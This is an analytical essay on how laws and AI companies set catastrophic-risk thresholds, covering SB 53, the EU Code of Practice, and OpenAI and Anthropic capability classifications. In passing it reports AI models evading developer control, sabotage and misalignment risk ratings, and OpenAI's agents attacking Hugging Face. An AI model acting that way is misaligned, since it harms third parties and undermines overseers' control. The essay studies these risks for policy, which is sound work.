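California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk by the size and the cause of the harm. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The AI model must also have done one of three things:

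- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that is already publicly available in a similar form. The statute requires both a large enough harm and one of the three causes, although the summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the two as alternatives.

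The two measures of harm are fairly consistent, unlike those in the 2026 Delphi study. At $10 million per death, 50 deaths equal $500 million, half the $1 billion limit on property damage.

SB 53 sets no minimum probability for the harm. The risk only has to be "foreseeable and material", which could describe a 10% or a 0.1% chance. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts this with the wording then proposed for New York's RAISE Act, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A 5% risk of killing 50 people might well be material, but few people would call the deaths probable.

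SB 53 leaves companies to set their own thresholds. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish and follow a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A California State Assembly committee noted in its analysis that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures.

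The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) involves more analysis. The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to model each systemic risk using scenarios and "state-of-the-art" methods, then estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may give the estimate in words. The Code's examples include a score of "moderate", a rating of "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact, and numerical ranges. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code never defines "state of the art".

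Companies then compare each risk with tiers they defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, but may also include risk estimates. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. A company may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing for a safety margin, and it must tell the EU's AI Office what conditions would invalidate its justification.

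Neither SB 53 nor the Code sets a maximum probability of harm. CSET, the Georgetown research centre where Lohn works, notes that companies choose their own acceptable level of risk under the Code, but that setting it in advance stops them from loosening it just before a release. A company can still change its framework, but it must record the change and the reasons, and in California it must publish both within 30 days.

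Two of the Code's less prominent requirements would help people check companies' calibration. Companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far, and may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. These forecasts will prove right or wrong within a few years. Companies must also consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" when setting their safety margins, so a company that has repeatedly underestimated its models should leave a wider margin. The record of forecasts will grow slowly, though, because each company makes only a few.

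Parts of both regimes may soon change. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers SB 53 covers, though this review does not have to include the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. In Europe, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that this threshold might soon cover hundreds of models instead of the 5 to 15 companies they had in mind. They suggested reviewing the chapter about every two years.

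### What "cannot rule out" means

Companies' own frameworks work much like the Code's tiers. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how companies typically use two kinds of threshold in sequence to decide when to assess a model further, add safeguards or pause. A company's judgement about such a threshold is a claim about bounds. The company can rule out a capability if every level compatible with the evidence is below the threshold, and can conclude that the model has it if every level is above. If the evidence is compatible with levels on both sides, the company can't rule the capability out.

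On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. Under the framework's April 2025 version, a model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. On 1 September, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical. It gave no probability with either judgement.

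The August statement is a weak claim about Astra because it would be true either if OpenAI had strong signs of the capability or if its tests were too poor to rule it out. The September classification is a stronger claim because OpenAI presented Astra as its first model to reach the level. One convincing set of demonstrations could support that claim, just as one plausible route to disaster can support a lower bound on a risk.

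A company can also put a model in a higher class as a precaution. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High (the level below Critical) for biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The same label can therefore mean either that the company has seen the capability or that it could not rule it out, and anyone estimating the risk needs to know which.

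Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model above the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but below the higher threshold for novel ones. Placing a model below a threshold is harder to justify than placing it above one, because testers may have failed to bring out its full ability, and a skilled attacker might find methods they did not try. Anthropic's earlier evidence came partly from the written planning exercise that biologists did with Mythos Preview. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but was still below the higher threshold. That judgment depends on how much uplift counts as crossing the threshold, as well as on the test results.

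The same system card rates the risk from misalignment, meaning harm from a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend, as "low". In an October 2025 report, Anthropic called a related risk, sabotage by Claude Opus 4, "very low, but not completely negligible". If the words mean the same in both documents, the risk has grown, but readers can't tell whether it doubled or rose a hundredfold. Nobody can score such ratings for accuracy later either, because a company that calls the risk "low" for ten models in a row and then has one serious accident could still claim to have been right every time.

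### How an unresolved danger changes priorities

A company can change what it does because it cannot rule out a danger, even before anyone has a good estimate of the risk. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had passed the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It released the model with stronger protections, including classifiers that block dangerous answers about such weapons, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and limits on how fast data can leave its servers, which would slow anyone trying to steal the model.

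OpenAI went further after its August judgement. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, and later limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The classification may not be the only reason for these changes, because OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

A company with a borderline result could run a more precise uplift trial, but this would need many more people than the 2025 biology trial, and the model might be out of date before the trial ended. Safeguards can reduce the need for a precise answer. In the third row of the table above, they raise the permitted uplift from 2 to 11, so a company that can only show that uplift is below 5 would be within the limit with safeguards but might exceed it without them. This works only if the safeguards stop 90% of attackers, so some of the evaluation effort should go into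 testing them. The company also needs to protect the model from theft, because someone who steals it can remove its safeguards.

### What a wrong classification costs

If a company wrongly treats a safe model as dangerous, it pays for unnecessary safeguards and delays useful work. For a cyber model, that work includes finding flaws for defenders to fix. If the company wrongly treats a dangerous model as safe, attackers may get help that nobody can take back, especially if anyone can download the model.

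Suppose strict safeguards cost $100 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. They are worth having if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1% ($100 million divided by $10 billion). If the safeguards would also deprive legitimate users of $1.9 billion in benefits, the total cost is $2 billion and the break-even chance rises to 20%. "Cannot rule out" might mean 0.5% or 30%, so the phrase alone doesn't show whether the precaution is worthwhile.

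The company and the public would also choose different break-even points, because the company pays for the safeguards while other people suffer most of the harm from an attack. If the company expected to bear only a tenth of that harm, it would install the $100 million safeguards only when the chance of danger exceeded 10%, instead of 1%. This is a good reason to accept Koessler and colleagues' view that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds.

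Too much caution can also make the classes less useful. If a company put every uncertain model in its top class, the label would no longer distinguish dangerous models from the rest, just as a forecast of a 50% chance of rain every day doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

### Should the thresholds be numbers?

Jackson and colleagues think current thresholds are too vague to enforce consistently. Their example is "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which identifies the right danger but lets two companies with identical test results reach opposite conclusions. Numerical estimates, such as those from their Bayesian networks, would also let regulators compare AI systems with each other and with older threats, and check how much a safeguard reduces the risk.

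Touzet and colleagues describe a process in which developers would model the risk, independent experts would audit the results, and regulators would compare them with preset tolerance levels before certifying a system. In the five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, safety rules combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. Current AI systems are too opaque for such guarantees, so Touzet and colleagues also want research into systems that developers can prove are safe.

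The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a more cautious position. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that risk thresholds are much harder to set for AI than for older technologies, because there is little historical data, systems may fail in unprecedented ways, and their effects depend on complex interactions with society. Setting thresholds also requires deciding how much risk to accept for the benefits, which the Forum thinks companies should not do alone. It accepts that risk thresholds could be a more direct basis for decisions once reliable estimates exist. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and reject probabilities of extinction from AI as a basis for policy. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) write in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it remains unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

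The worked example shows why false precision is a serious concern. The permitted uplift without safeguards is 1.2 if the baseline risk is 1 in 1,000, but 5 if it is 1 in 20,000. A regulator who announced a limit of 2.0 would imply that the baseline is known far more precisely than it is.

It also shows how a company that wanted permission for more uplift could raise the limit by arguing that attacks are very rare without AI. Feynman suggested that NASA's managers might have quoted tiny accident probabilities for a similar reason, to assure the government of success and keep the agency's funding. The pressure on an estimate is even greater when it must satisfy a fixed limit, since a slightly higher figure could keep the company from releasing a product.

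But stating a threshold in words does not remove this pressure. A company that wants to release a model can decide that the uplift is not "meaningful" or that the risk is "low" without producing a calculation that others can check. Critics could challenge Fouchier's bird flu estimate factor by factor because he published his inputs. If he had written only that the risk was negligible, they would have had much less to dispute.

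The strongest objection is therefore to using numerical thresholds as automatic pass marks. Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform decisions without settling them, as the NRC did with the 1975 reactor study, and would give the estimates more weight as they become more reliable. In the meantime, a company could publish the tolerated risk, the baseline and the uplift behind each capability threshold, with a range for each. Outsiders could then see whether the company changed a threshold because of new evidence or because it was willing to tolerate more risk.
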